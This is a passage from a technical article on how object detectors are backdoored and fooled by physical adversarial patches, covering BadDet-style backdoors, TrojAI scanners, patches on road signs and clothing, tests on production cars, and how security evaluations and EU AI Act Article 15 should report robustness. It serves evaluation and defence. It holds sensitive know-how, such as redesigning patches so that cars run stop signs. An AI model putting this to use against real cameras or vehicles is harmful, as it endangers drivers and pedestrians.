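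Another option is to run a person detector before the pose model and compare the two outputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a backdoor in the detector as well.

### Backdoors in detectors

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced four such attacks, described here with "person" as the target class. In *generation*, the trigger makes the detector report a person who isn't there. In *regional misclassification*, a trigger on an object makes the detector label that object a person. In *global misclassification*, one trigger in the corner of the picture makes it label every object a person. In *disappearance*, a trigger on a person makes the detector miss that person.

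Each cell gives the clean mAP at IoU 0.5, then the attack success rate in percent:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 69.6 / 98.1 | 38.6 / 95.4 | 78.7 / 98.3 | 54.1 / 95.8 |
| Regional misclassification | 67.2 / 88.2 | 36.1 / 62.8 | 74.8 / 75.7 | 53.4 / 59.4 |
| Global misclassification | 66.4 / 61.5 | 35.3 / 47.4 | 73.2 / 75.7 | 52.4 / 48.5 |
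| Disappearance | 76.7 / 67.3 | 36.9 / 80.0 | 78.2 / 55.3 | 53.9 / 57.4 |

The disappearance row uses a larger VOC training set than the other rows. Success is the share of attempts that work, which for disappearance means the share of people with the trigger patch whose box vanishes or drops below a confidence of 0.5. The same patch hid fewer than 5% of people from detectors without a backdoor, so the attack didn't work simply by covering people up.

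Chan and colleagues report a loss in clean performance of under 10%. The unpoisoned Faster R-CNN that Xie and colleagues attacked in 2017 had the same backbone and the same VOC 2007 training images. It scored 69.1, within the range of the first three rows.

Even a test that includes the trigger can miss the backdoor if it reports only mAP. When Chan and colleagues put triggers on the people in COCO's test images and kept the true labels, Faster R-CNN's AP on people fell from 56.8 to 11.2. Its mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9 to 36.1.

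Many developers download a detector trained on COCO and train it further on their own photographs. Chan and colleagues took detectors trained on poisoned COCO data and trained them further on clean VOC images. For Faster R-CNN, the generation attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time and the disappearance attack 63.0%, while the detectors scored 75.6 and 78.6, respectively, on clean images. The success rates of the two misclassification attacks fell below 20%.

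### Which backdoors would the clean score catch?

Some backdoors do lower the clean score a lot. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, compared their own disappearance attack with UBA, an earlier one that only tampers with the training data. Each attack column gives clean COCO mAP, then the success rate:

| Detector | No backdoor | UBA | BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 37.6 / 28.7 | 38.0 / 97.0 |
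| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 20.4 / 44.4 | 36.1 / 98.5 |
| DINO | 50.4 | 41.6 / 97.9 | 44.4 / 97.6 |

Anyone who tested the Faster R-CNN with UBA's backdoor would see that something was wrong. BadDet+ lowers the scores of FCOS and Faster R-CNN by only about a point. It lowers DINO's score by six points, which a buyer might notice if they knew what DINO normally scores. But the backdoored DINO still beats the clean versions of the other two detectors, so a buyer choosing among those three by their scores on clean images would pick the one with the backdoor.

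Dunnett and colleagues also found that published success rates can overstate how well an attack works. In their COCO tests, BadDet's regional misclassification attack made FCOS predict the attacker's class for 99.5% of triggered objects, but for 75.9% of triggered objects, FCOS also predicted the correct class in a second box. BadDet+ reduced the share with both predictions to 2.8%.

An attack's success rate can also mean little without the detector's score on clean images. A detector that never finds people would have a 100% success rate at hiding people who carry a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) recorded a success rate of 100% in every disappearance test on one detector, GLIP. The paper counted an attack as successful only if the trigger at least halved the AP of the target class and the AP on clean images was higher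 than before the attacker's tuning.

### Searching the model for a trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't find it by trying every possibility. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values, so there are $256^{768}$ different patches, and each could go in many positions in the image.

TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, set out to test better ways of searching models for backdoors, also called Trojans. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained thousands of models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams submitted software to identify the backdoored ones. TrojAI scores the software, using the models as the test set.

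Two rounds covered object detection. For round 10, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022) supplied object detectors trained on COCO. Round 13, described in NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, used artificial traffic scenes and aerial photographs. The triggers in that round could relabel, delete, move or add boxes, and some worked only in a certain colour or position. NIST also put decoy triggers in clean models. The scanners had ten minutes per model and no advance access to the test models.

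*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) states that models had to meet an accuracy standard before release. The poisoned detectors had therefore already passed a check of ordinary performance.

One of the best scanners, ODSCAN, picks a pair of classes, such as "person" and "dog", and uses the model's gradients to look for a patch that makes the model label one as the other. If it finds a patch that works well enough, it reports a backdoor. Older scanners took an average of 50 hours per detector, while ODSCAN takes a few minutes.

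ODSCAN's ROC-AUC was 0.951 in round 10 and 0.926 in round 13. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Over both rounds, ODSCAN's accuracy averaged 94%, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

These are good results, but half of the test models had backdoors, and the share among downloaded models is probably far lower. Suppose 1% of 10,000 models have backdoors and a scanner classifies 94% of each kind correctly. It would flag 94 models with backdoors and 594 clean ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

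False alarms are hard to avoid because ODSCAN's search is nearly the same computation as an adversarial patch attack. Reese and colleagues report that patches with success rates above 50% exist even for detectors nobody has tampered with. The patches ODSCAN recovers from real backdoors often succeed only 50–70% of the time.

Scanning each incoming image for a trigger has similar problems. Chan and colleagues' defence, Detector Cleanse, blends other objects into each predicted box and flags the image if the resulting class probabilities are abnormal. For disappearance attacks, they report a false rejection rate of 5.0% and a false acceptance rate of 7.7% at a middle setting. These rates are consistent with the reported accuracy of 87.3% only if both are percentages of all 1,000 test images, half of which were clean. If so, the defence flagged about 10% of the clean images and missed about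 15% of the poisoned ones.

Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. When Dunnett and colleagues trained backdoored traffic-sign detectors further on 50 or 100 clean images, disappearance attacks still succeeded more than 40% of the time in most cases. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) did better by generating images that set off the backdoor and training the detector to handle them. On COCO, this reduced the median success rate of the BadDet+ attack to below 33%.

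The same paper found that detectors with lower clean scores were harder to repair, because their ordinary mistakes are hard to tell from the backdoor's effects. TrojAI's organisers had the same trouble with inaccurate models. A model with a high clean score can still have a backdoor, but the backdoor may be easier to find.

### Would an attacker have enough access?

A common objection is that all these attacks need access to the training data or the model. Someone who trains their own detector on an official copy of COCO may never give an attacker that access.

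Zhang and colleagues reply that attackers can break into a company's storage, work for its cloud provider, or post poisoned images online for others to collect. The last route is less convincing for a dataset like COCO, because Invisibility Cloak needs false labels as well as altered images, and COCO's organisers arranged the labelling themselves. An attack called Align doesn't change the labels, but it hid only 32% to 38% of objects when Dunnett and colleagues tested it on COCO.

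The number of poisoned images matters too. One hundred were enough for the pose models, but Chan and colleagues and *ODPure* (2026), a test of a defence for detectors, both poisoned 10% to 30% of the training images. Ten per cent of COCO's 118,000 training images is 11,800, which would be difficult to hide from an organisation that checks its data. Dunnett and colleagues found that some attacks that used only poisoned data remained unreliable even when the researchers poisoned every eligible image.

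Many users download trained weights or pay another company to train a model for them, and whoever supplies the model can poison as much of the training data as they like. BadDet+ assumes such an attacker, who also changes the training loss to penalise the detector for recognising an object that carries the trigger. TrojAI was designed for the same situation, in which the buyer receives a finished model and may never see its training data.

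## Do results on benchmark images hold for printed patches and working cameras?

Results on benchmark images are a poor guide to how a printed patch will perform in front of a camera. Most tests find that patches fool detectors less often on real objects than in edited photographs, and an attack that hides a stop sign in many video frames may not make a car drive past it. But some printed patches work every time, even on a recent production car, and an attacker who puts stickers on road signs doesn't have to limit the change to each pixel to 8/255.

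### From the image file to the street

An attacker can set the exact value of every pixel when editing an image file, but controls only the print when pinning a printed pattern to someone's coat. Printers can't reproduce every colour, shade dulls the pattern, and folds in the cloth distort it. The camera adds noise, and also blur if it or the wearer is moving.

Distance determines how many pixels the pattern gets. If a camera's focal length is $f$ pixels, an object $L$ metres wide at a distance of $D$ metres has a width in the image of

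$$\frac{fL}{D} \text{ pixels}.$$

With $f = 1{,}000$, a patch 25 cm wide covers 50 pixels at 5 metres but 5 pixels at 50 metres, which is too few to show fine detail. If the camera sees the patch at an angle of 60° from head-on, the patch's width in the image halves.

A working camera also produces video, and most systems combine the frames. A *tracker* links the detections of one object over time. It typically drops an object only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. One setting for driving software uses six frames, and another uses 40. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of hiding a pedestrian in each frame, independently of the other frames. The chance that the detector misses her in all of the next six frames is $0.7^6$, or 12%, and the chance for the next 40 is less than one in a million. In real video, misses tend to come in runs because the angle and light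 change slowly, so long gaps are more likely than this calculation implies.

### What a pasted patch tests

Researchers usually test a patch by pasting it onto the people or objects in a benchmark's photographs and scoring the detector again. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its patches lowered one detector's mAP to 6.95 on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and another's to 0.40 on COCO.

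Pasting a patch into a benchmark photograph takes little work and keeps the human labels valid. It shows that a pattern of a certain size and position can mislead the detector. But the patch usually keeps its full contrast and faces the camera, and each photograph shows only one view of the person. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls COCO and VOC unsuitable for testing physical attacks because such attacks change the object before anyone takes the picture.

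Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how far pasting can mislead. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. They then pasted the same patches into computer-rendered pictures of the scenes from the same camera positions, adjusting each patch's shape for the view. Their own method, AdvScene, instead builds a 3D model of the scene and fixes the patch to the object's surface. The target was an image classifier, not a detector, and success meant that it gave the attacker's chosen label. The table shows success rates in percent:

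| Distance | Angle from head-on | Printed | Pasted | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
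| All | all | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

The overall figures for printed and pasted patches differ by only 6 points, because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Pasting greatly overstated patches' success from close up and to the side, and understated it head-on and beyond 3 metres. AdvScene was much closer to the printed results at short range but overstated success beyond 3 metres. Angle alone doesn't explain the results, since printed patches worked well at steep angles from 1 to 3 metres away.

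Yuan and Zhang also used AdvScene to test patches meant to make two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, miss objects. The patches worked best near the view they were designed for, and their effect faded faster away from that view in 28 driving scenes than around single objects. The two detectors were vulnerable from different positions. Larger patches were generally stronger but still failed from unfavourable distances and angles.

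### APRICOT: photographs of printed patches

For *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), 20 volunteers photographed printed patches in public places with their phones. The dataset has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, each 10 inches across. The patches are meant to make three COCO-trained detectors report one of ten objects that isn't there, such as a person, a cat or a suitcase.

A patch counted as successful if the detector drew a box on it with a confidence above 0.3. The box had to overlap the patch with an IoU of at least 0.1 and be no more than twice its size. Braunegg and colleagues also pasted the patches into COCO images for comparison. The photographed patches usually filled about 2% of the picture, while the pasted ones filled 5% to 25%, so an overall comparison is unfair to the printed patches. The rows marked "small" include only patches that filled less than 10%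 of the picture. All figures are percentages, for patches aimed at the detector named:

| Detector | Patches | Target class, pasted | Target class, photographed | Any class, pasted | Any class, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | all | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| Faster R-CNN | small | 7 | 15 | 80 | 41 |
| RetinaNet | all | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |
| RetinaNet | small | 5 | 1 | 61 | 27 |
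| SSD | all | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| SSD | small | 3 | 1 | 53 | 14 |

Much of the drop in success for target classes comes from patch size. Among small patches, the photographed ones aimed at Faster R-CNN did better than the pasted ones. Success with any class still falls by about half or more, although even in this comparison the photographed patches were mostly smaller.

The "any class" figures may overstate how much the pattern itself matters. The detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, so they were partly reacting to a brightly coloured shape.

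A defence trained on pasted patches also worked on printed ones. Braunegg and colleagues trained a patch detector using only patches pasted into COCO images, and it found printed patches with an AP of 94.3 at IoU 0.5. A version trained on squares and circles of random noise did almost as well, at 93.6. Patches that survive printing tend to be conspicuous, which helps the defender, but an attacker who knew about the detector could probably design less obvious ones.

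### REAP: patches on real road signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, wanted more images than anyone could photograph with printed patches. They took 14,651 road signs from street photographs and worked out how a patch on each sign would look, given the camera angle and the light. If $P$ is a colour value in the patch, its value in the picture is

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ adjust the contrast and brightness to match the sign. On a shaded sign with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, white becomes 0.6 and black becomes 0.1, so the patch loses half its contrast. Hingun and colleagues chose this method after comparing several with 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch.

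The attacker had full access to each detector but had to use the same patch for every sign of a type. This table gives the average percentage of signs that each detector missed or put in the wrong class:

| Detector | No patch | One 10 × 10 inch patch | Two 10 × 20 inch patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3 | 15.4 | 50.0 |
| YOLOF | 18.5 | 33.7 | 72.8 |
| DINO | 14.1 | 32.0 | 62.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial training | 3.1 | 3.8 | 13.9 |
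| YOLOF, adversarial training | 21.0 | 22.5 | 57.7 |
| DINO, adversarial training | 9.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The small patch adds 11 to 18 points for the ordinary detectors, much less than white-box attacks on whole images usually achieve. But the two large patches hide at least half the signs.

Adversarially trained DINO did better with patches than without them. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to patches, and it may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. They designed a separate patch for each sign to check whether their attack had been too weak. The attack still rarely succeeded against this detector, but they say the result needs more research.

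For comparison, they tested a common shortcut, which is to paste a patch onto a drawing of a sign and put the drawing into a photograph. For this they used a simpler version of REAP, with 11 types of sign, and counted only signs that the detector found without a patch. The small patch hid 73% of the drawn signs from Faster R-CNN but 39% of the real ones. For YOLOF, the figures were 89% and 39%. (These figures come from the paper's results table. Its text gives smaller effects for this version of REAP.) The largest gap was for adversarially trained YOLOF, at 73% and 13%. Results on the drawings also poorly predicted which types of real sign were easiest to hide.

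Lighting accounted for more of the gap than angle did. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the share of signs the patches hid rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

REAP still doesn't test printed patches or video. Its attacker designed each patch from only a few photographs, so an attacker with more photographs might do better.

### PADetBench: patterns in a driving simulator

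A simulator can show every attack under exactly the same conditions, which isn't possible outdoors. The first version of *PADetBench* (2024) tested 20 physical attacks on 48 COCO-trained detectors, and the current version lists 23 attacks and the same number of detectors. Lian and colleagues put each pattern on a simulated car or person and generated 7,200 images per attack, varying the weather, place, distance and camera angle. They define the attack success rate as the share of recall that the detector loses:

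$$1 - \frac{\text{recall under attack}}{\text{recall on clean images}}.$$

If recall falls from 90% to 72%, for example, the success rate is 20%. Most attacks on person detection scored below 20%. Some attacks on car detection exceeded 70%, but others also stayed below 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest that the car attacks did better because their designers accounted for the object's three-dimensional shape, while most of the person attacks used flat patches.

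The results also differed from those in the attacks' original papers. PADetBench uses more varied conditions and newer detectors, and many of the patterns were designed to fool older ones. The attacks' low scores are therefore partly due to the usual weakness of attacks on detectors they weren't designed for. Here too, detectors with high scores on clean images weren't reliably more resistant.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), patches placed off the vehicle were the strongest in digital tests, but patches on the vehicle generally worked better in the real world. A digital test can therefore rank two attacks in the wrong order. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its attack kept a high success rate after printing and in real scenes.

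### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A driving system can miss a stop sign in most frames and still stop, as long as it finds the sign in time to brake. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors found them. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and brakes, driving at 25 to 35 miles per hour, and made it miss stop signs at the same rates.

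The published attacks hid the signs from the detector in up to 71% of frames, but the car never ran a stop sign. The attacks worked mostly at long range. The car needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour, and at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames under one of the attacks.

The 71% figure is also a poor measure of the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector, YOLOv2, never found the sign even without a patch. Averaged over the same ranges, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. Yuan and Zhang avoid this problem in their detector tests by subtracting the failure rate without a patch.

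Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking:

| Attack and detector | Version | Frames hidden, all distances | Frames hidden, braking range | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| RP2, YOLOv2 | redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40–100% |
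| FTE, YOLOv5 | original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10–100% |

The ranges in the last column cover different speeds. On average, the redesign raised the rate of missed stops by about 70 points, but the overall share of hidden frames by only about 20.

Even the results with no missed stops depend on the car's braking and tracker settings. With gentler braking, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused missed stops in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The simulation also dropped detections at random, so it probably had fewer long gaps in detection than real video with the same miss rate.

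A published T-shirt pattern already led to collisions with pedestrians in 47% of simulated runs on average, and a redesigned one did so in 82%. The simulation modelled only camera detections, so a real car with radar or lidar might still detect the pedestrian.

### Production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years to find out whether such results were typical. Many cars use a camera to detect road signs and display them to the driver. The attacks were meant to keep a stop sign or a 25 mph sign off the display.

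Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, giving five functions to attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues computed three published attacks against each of two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tried the six results on every function, for 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park in sunny weather.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded (6.7%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. One of the attacks, FTE, had fooled a commercial car in its own paper but failed on all four here.

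The two attacks that succeeded hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives. Both had been computed on detectors trained on COCO, which has a stop sign class. One had a transfer rate of only 18.9% in its original paper, so a weak result on research models didn't mean this car was safe.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four.

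Three of the four cars turned out to remember signs. The researchers showed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The cars still acted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If there are $n$ such moments and an attack succeeds at each one independently with probability $p$, its chances are

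$$p^n \text{ for hiding a sign}, \qquad 1 - (1-p)^n \text{ for faking one}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 10$, these are 0.1% and 99.9%. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took this memory into account, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

But memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the only car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that missed its stop sign has it.

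### Do benchmark attacks overstate the danger?

Benchmark results often overstate the threat to a camera on a street. A white-box attack that brings mAP close to zero has to change pixel values after the camera has recorded them, and someone with that access could usually replace the whole picture. Pasting patches into images is a more realistic test, but REAP shows that it can greatly overstate an attack's success. Even an attack that fools the detector in most frames may not affect what a car that relies on it does.

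But a physical attacker can also make changes that benchmark attackers can't. A perturbation budget of 8/255 allows only faint changes, while a patch can turn black into white, so a detector that resists faint changes to the whole image may still fail against a patch. Hingun and colleagues argue that large patches are less of a threat because people would notice them. That is reasonable for a busy street, but a patch only has to stay up until the target car passes, and passers-by may take it for graffiti.

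Physical tests can also understate the danger, because they report averages over many attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried six patterns against stop sign recognition in the car that failed, and two worked every time. Someone who rented the same model could have found one of those two in an afternoon.

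## What should a security evaluation report besides the clean score?

A security evaluation should report a detector's score at several attack strengths, how many people it misses at the confidence threshold its user has set, and whether anyone has checked it for a backdoor. It should also describe the attacker for each figure, because 30 mAP against someone who can edit every pixel is a much better result than 30 mAP against someone who can only wear a printed patch.

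### Describing the attacker

Security researchers call this description a *threat model*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST also known as AI 100-2, provides a vocabulary for writing one. It classifies attacks by whether they happen during training or in use, and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

| What the attacker wants | NIST's term | Example for a person detector |
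|---|---|---|
| To disrupt the service | availability breakdown | so many boxes that the video lags |
| To cause wrong outputs | integrity violation | no box around an intruder |
| To extract information | privacy compromise | finding out whether a certain photograph was in the training set |

Robust mAP measures only wrong outputs.

The NIST taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may be able to change the training images, their labels, the model's weights, its source code or the images it receives in use, or only to send it images and read its answers. A backdoor attack that poisons data requires access both before training, to tamper with the images, and in use, to show the trigger to the camera.

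NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. A grey-box attacker might know the detector's design but not its weights. A white-box attacker knows both, as well as any defences, so a white-box test of a defended detector has to include adaptive attacks.

Testers who consider only skilled attackers may overlook the most common ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, without computing any gradients. For a camera over a door, the equivalent might be a hood or an open umbrella, which are easy to test.

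### Defining success

HEART is a software library for attacking models and measuring the damage. The procedure in its *Evaluation Metrics* computes clean mAP and mAP after the attack, then separately measures objects the detector no longer finds, objects it reports that aren't there, and objects it puts in the wrong class. Winter and colleagues proposed AP-loc and CSR for a similar purpose.

HEART also distinguishes *robust performance*, which covers all samples, from *adversarial performance*, which covers only those the model got right before the attack. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 people in clean images and only 20 of those 80 under attack:

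$$\text{robust recall} = \frac{20}{100} = 20\%, \qquad \text{adversarial recall} = \frac{20}{80} = 25\%.$$

The first figure measures what a guard would experience, and the second measures only the damage the attack caused. Most photographs contain several objects, so the report also has to state whether a "sample" is an image or an object.

The report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, including the list of images, the IoU and confidence thresholds, the attacker's budget, and the number of attack steps. It should also specify whether the attacker changes the image before or after the detector resizes it, since resizing can undo most of an attack.

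The report should also identify the exact version of the model. To run a detector on a camera, developers often compress it by storing its weights as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this loss of precision can make a model easier to attack, so the original model's robustness score may not hold for the compressed version.

### Security evaluation curves

HEART's documentation recommends measuring how an attack's effect changes with the attacker's effort, such as the size of the perturbation or the number of queries to the model. A plot of the score against attack strength is called a *security evaluation curve*.

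Let $S(\epsilon)$ be the lowest score that any attack can achieve with budget $\epsilon$. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so

$$\epsilon_1 \le \epsilon_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad S(\epsilon_1) \ge S(\epsilon_2).$$

The true curve of score against attack budget never rises. If a measured curve rises, the attack must have missed better options at the larger budget. Testers can also check the score at a budget of 128/255, which lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same plain grey. That score should be close to zero. If it isn't, the attack is faulty, and the scores at smaller budgets are probably also too high.

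A single point on the curve can give the wrong ranking. In Li and colleagues' tests on COCO, Faster R-CNN with ordinary training scored higher on clean images, but the adversarially trained version scored higher at 4/255, so the two curves must cross somewhere in between. The two published points don't show where. If the curves cross at 0.5/255, the adversarially trained detector is better against nearly every attacker, but if they cross at 3.5/255, the ordinary one is better against anyone limited to very faint changes.

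A score can also be of little use if the perturbation is too large. The two pose systems that Shah and colleagues attacked on COCO both scored very poorly at 8/255, but one of them kept about half its mAP at 1/255.

The horizontal axis could instead be the size of a patch or the number of poisoned training images. Whichever axis the tester chooses, an attack with too little computing time makes the whole curve look better, so testers can keep adding steps until the score stops falling.

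### A sample report

Suppose a company wants to put a person detector over a warehouse door. **All the figures in this sample report are invented.**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | to enter without setting off the alarm |
| Knowledge | the weights and any defences |
| Permitted changes, digital test | every colour value, up to the stated budget, after resizing |
| Permitted changes, patch trial | one printed sheet, 30 by 42 cm, on the front of a coat |
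| Success, digital test | no "person" box with a confidence of at least 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.5 |
| Success, patch trial | the alarm stays silent for the whole walk to the door |
| Images | COCO's 5,000 validation images from 2017; 300 filmed walks to the door |
| Model | the 8-bit version installed on the camera |

For the digital test, the testers ran vanishing, fabrication and general attacks with 100 steps each. Each cell gives the worst result from any of the three:

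| Budget | COCO mAP | People missed | False "person" boxes per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 | 20% | 6 |
| 1/255 | 38 | 41% | 30 |
| 2/255 | 24 | 66% | 110 |
| 4/255 | 9 | 88% | 420 |
| 8/255 | 2 | 97% | 900 |

At 1/255, the detector misses twice as many people as it did before the attack. A buyer who saw only the mAP column might think the attack was mild, because 38 is about what an ordinary Faster R-CNN gets on clean photographs. The table includes the last column because a lower alarm threshold would reduce the share of people missed but cause more false alarms.

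In the patch trial, each walker wore a different pattern, drawn at random from a large collection of published patches. The alarm went off on all 300 walks. This is compatible with the 97% in the digital test because the digital attacker, unlike the walkers, can edit the video before it reaches the detector. The company can guard against such edits by securing the camera and its network, but it can't stop people from wearing coats with these patterns.

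The backdoor check needs its own entry:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the weights | a public repository |
| Scan for triggers | none found |
| Scanner's record on test models | flagged 90% of those with backdoors, cleared 90% of the clean ones |

If 1% of the models in that repository have backdoors, the chance that this one does, given a clear scan, is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.9} \approx 0.0011,$$

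or about 1 in 900. This assumes that any backdoor resembles those in the scanner's test models. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors that are undetectable in theory, though nobody yet knows whether they are practical.

Some poisoning doesn't need a separate check. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attack meant to ruin a model's overall performance usually shows up in its ordinary scores.

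### What 300 failed attacks prove

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is $0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$. A run of 300 failures would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were 1% or higher. The exact 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%.$$

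For large $n$, this is close to $3/n$.

The attempts have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one walk are nearly identical, so they count as little more than one attempt. If the testers had used only ten patterns, with 30 walks each, the upper limit on the share of patterns that work would be based on a sample of ten, which gives $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or 26%.

Even a 1% attack success rate may be too high if the attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, it gives a 63% chance of at least one success.

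A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to attacks drawn the same way as the 300. If the collection holds a million patterns, up to about 9,900 of them could work every time without contradicting the result. An attacker who has the weights can compute a pattern that is likely to work instead of drawing one at random, and that pattern needn't be in the collection.

More random attempts don't fix this, so testers also have to try to break the specific detector they are testing. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and cite a study in which Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. A report could state how long the testers spent on such attacks and what they tried. This is less exact than a confidence limit, but a buyer can learn more from it about the risk from a determined attacker.

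### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The law will require some providers to document this kind of testing. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but it sets no minimum score (European Commission, *Article 15*).

Providers must state the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Clean mAP might count as such a metric, but reporting it wouldn't satisfy the rest of the article. A later paragraph requires systems to withstand people who exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, also requires the instructions to describe the robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested the system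 for.

The EU AI Act and machine learning researchers use "robustness" differently, a gap that *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) examines. Researchers use the word for resistance to both attacks and natural changes such as fog. Article 15 of the Act uses "robustness" in a paragraph on errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" in another on attackers. On a plain reading, a detector's score in fog belongs under robustness and its "robust mAP" under cybersecurity. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention cybersecurity there by name.

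Whether a detector is high-risk depends on its use. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes two high-risk categories. The first is safety components of regulated products, which under the draft guidelines include systems that time lift doors. A detector that keeps the doors from closing on someone would probably qualify. The second is listed uses such as law enforcement, border control and critical infrastructure. A detector that switches on the lights at home would usually fall outside both.

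These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which include Article 15.

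### The missing standards

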